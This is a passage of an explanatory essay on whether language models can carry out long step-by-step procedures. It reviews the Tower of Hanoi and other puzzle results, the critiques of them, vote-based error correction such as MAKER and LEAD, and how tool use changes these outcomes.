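In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all without tools. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and then fell to about zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The team concluded that the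 models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that models' answers have a length limit and that models sometimes cut a list of moves short on purpose, writing that the pattern continues. Lawsen also noticed that Apple had marked models wrong on cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, that had no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across.

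Lawsen then changed the task, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the moves for 15 disks. The models nearly always wrote a correct function in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experimental set-up and reinterpreted the collapse as an "agentic gap".

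Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having meant it as "obvious satire". The River Crossing error was still real, but the point about answer length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a 64,000-token answer has room for 12 disks, yet the models failed well below 12. The paper attributes these earlier failures to models stopping too soon.

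In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached, so answer length could no longer be the problem. The model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four when given only solvable cases. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

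In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded to critics by dropping the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they stood by their main result. They noted that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255, long before reaching any length limit. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

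An abrupt collapse isn't itself evidence that a model lacks the algorithm. Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so even a small constant error rate per move makes the success rate fall steeply, as the last column of the table shows. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) overlooks this. It reports sharp drops on nine puzzles in models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and takes abrupt failure as a sign of brittle heuristics. But the paper also gives the compounding formula, which predicts a sharp drop on the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional errors.

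But a constant error rate doesn't explain Apple's results either. At one error in 40 moves, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46 percent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. The same model also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. So its error rate varied irregularly with the size of the puzzle.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a failed run. On a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves, Qwen3-4B without reasoning got the first 22 moves right and then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It listed 40 more moves, many of them impossible, and its output ended at move 63 with a statement that it had finished.

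### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, without tools. Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The call omits the rest of the history, so the model can't condition on old mistakes.

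MAKER corrects errors by voting. For each step, it samples answers from the model until one has three more votes than any other. It throws away answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

To see why a lead of a few votes is enough, suppose the model gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong move. Voting ends when one move is k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes turns each sequence that the wrong move wins into one that the right move wins. The new sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones instead of k fewer, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The odds that the right move wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to one. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the odds are 999³ to one, or about a billion to one. The chance of any mistake in 1,048,575 moves is then about 0.1 percent.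 Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 999, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The calculation requires errors to be independent between samples, but they weren't fully independent. In the full run, more steps got two wrong answers in a row than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these repeated errors.

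### Steps where voting fails

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (March 2026) showed that the method breaks down on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. A row of n red checkers and a row of n blue ones must swap places across a single empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé also put the strategy in the prompt and allowed no tools. The table shows how often o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model set to low effort, solved the whole puzzle.

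| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With voting, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76 percent over 143 moves to 16 percent over 168 because its errors were concentrated on a few moves. If every move were equally hard, the rate would have fallen only to about 72 percent. On the few hard moves, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time and usually in the same way, so more votes only reinforced the mistake. The next call received only the wrong position, so the model couldn't recover.

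The hard moves required the model to copy a long run of identical checkers. o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Small transformers have similar trouble copying sequences with repeats. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position much easier to copy. Numbering the checkers might also help, but Pushkin and Abbé left that for future work.

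Their own method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. If the votes on a move aren't unanimous, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and LEAD counts the predictions for the disputed move. This works because a move can be harder to predict when the model starts with it than when the model starts a few moves earlier. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 at low effort got its hardest move right half the time when it began there, but every time when it began two or three moves earlier. LEAD uses many tokens; o4-mini needed about seven million to solve the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour.

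### What running code changes

An interpreter doesn't accumulate errors, so the model only has to write the right program once. If it does that with probability q, its chance of success is q whether the task takes ten steps or ten million, as long as the machine has enough time and memory. For short tasks, carrying out the steps in text may be better. On tasks of up to about 51 steps, a model that makes one error in a thousand steps is more likely to succeed than one that writes the right program 95 percent of the time.

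In the addition study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy didn't drop substantially with length. It usually wrote a few lines of Python. Bie and colleagues traced its remaining errors to cases where it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

The program itself can also be faulty. A JavaScript program produced the wrong answer key in sanand0's multiplication check. JavaScript's ordinary numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so at the size of that product they can represent only multiples of 16. They can't represent the true answer, which is odd. A program with such a fault gives the same wrong answer every time, so running it again won't reveal the problem.

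In some systems, the model directs a procedure and tools carry out the individual steps. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026) compared this with written reasoning alone on arithmetic expressions. At 30 operations, tools raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.5-Air, they cut mathematical failures from 341 to 126. Almost half of the remaining failures came from doing operations in the wrong order, because the model still chose the order. On short expressions, tools sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, since each call is another chance to make a mistake.

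*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), also from September, used a procedure with much less room for error, since a single wrong digit ruins the result. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, computed MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a short code. Tools did all the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next. The study reports that a model can finish the procedure if it has the right context. At 99.9 percent accuracy per call, a model would succeed 82 percent of the time. A model that can run Python needs only one call, because Python includes MD5.

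### Where the algorithm is

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately tested models without tools. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to solve the integrals in an exam, and argue that tools improve answers without improving reasoning. This is a good reason to test execution in text. But execution is only part of having an algorithm. A model that writes a correct Tower of Hanoi program for any number of disks has expressed the algorithm completely, even if it can't follow it for 255 moves.

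Considering which parts of a system could be replaced helps show where its algorithm came from. Any Lua interpreter would run Lawsen's functions equally well, so the algorithm in them came from the model. In the million-move run, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program passed on the positions and counted the votes. Any model that could reliably follow the instructions for one move would have worked, so the algorithm belonged to the combined system, and GPT-4.1 mini contributed a single step of it.

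Under the standard proposed earlier, failures should disappear when a named resource grows and the weights stay the same. The combined system does well by this standard on the Tower of Hanoi, where the resource is the number of votes. The same system, with the same kind of instructions, fails it on Checkers Jumping because adding votes doesn't remove the failures.

None of these tests involves program induction from examples. In the Hanoi experiments, the researchers supplied the strategy or the model had already learned it. Shojaee and colleagues think standard solutions to their puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes the Lua function may be reproducing one.

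### What outside tests can't settle

Testing for length generalisation requires knowing how long the training inputs were, but companies rarely publish what their models trained on. If a model adds 60-digit numbers well, outsiders can't tell whether it extended a rule learned from shorter sums or practised on millions of 60-digit ones. Testing with random numbers rules out memorised answers but not this kind of practice. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models they tested did worse on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi because large examples of River Crossing are rare on the web, but they can't check this.

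A company can also replace the model behind a product, raise its default reasoning effort or connect it to a calculator, and some products hide the reasoning that would show which of these happened. When a newer model solves a nine-digit multiplication that an older one got wrong, the cause could be better execution, more training on multiplication or a tool. Open models such as gpt-oss-120b avoid part of this problem because anyone can rerun the same weights with the same settings, but they tend to be less capable than the best commercial models.
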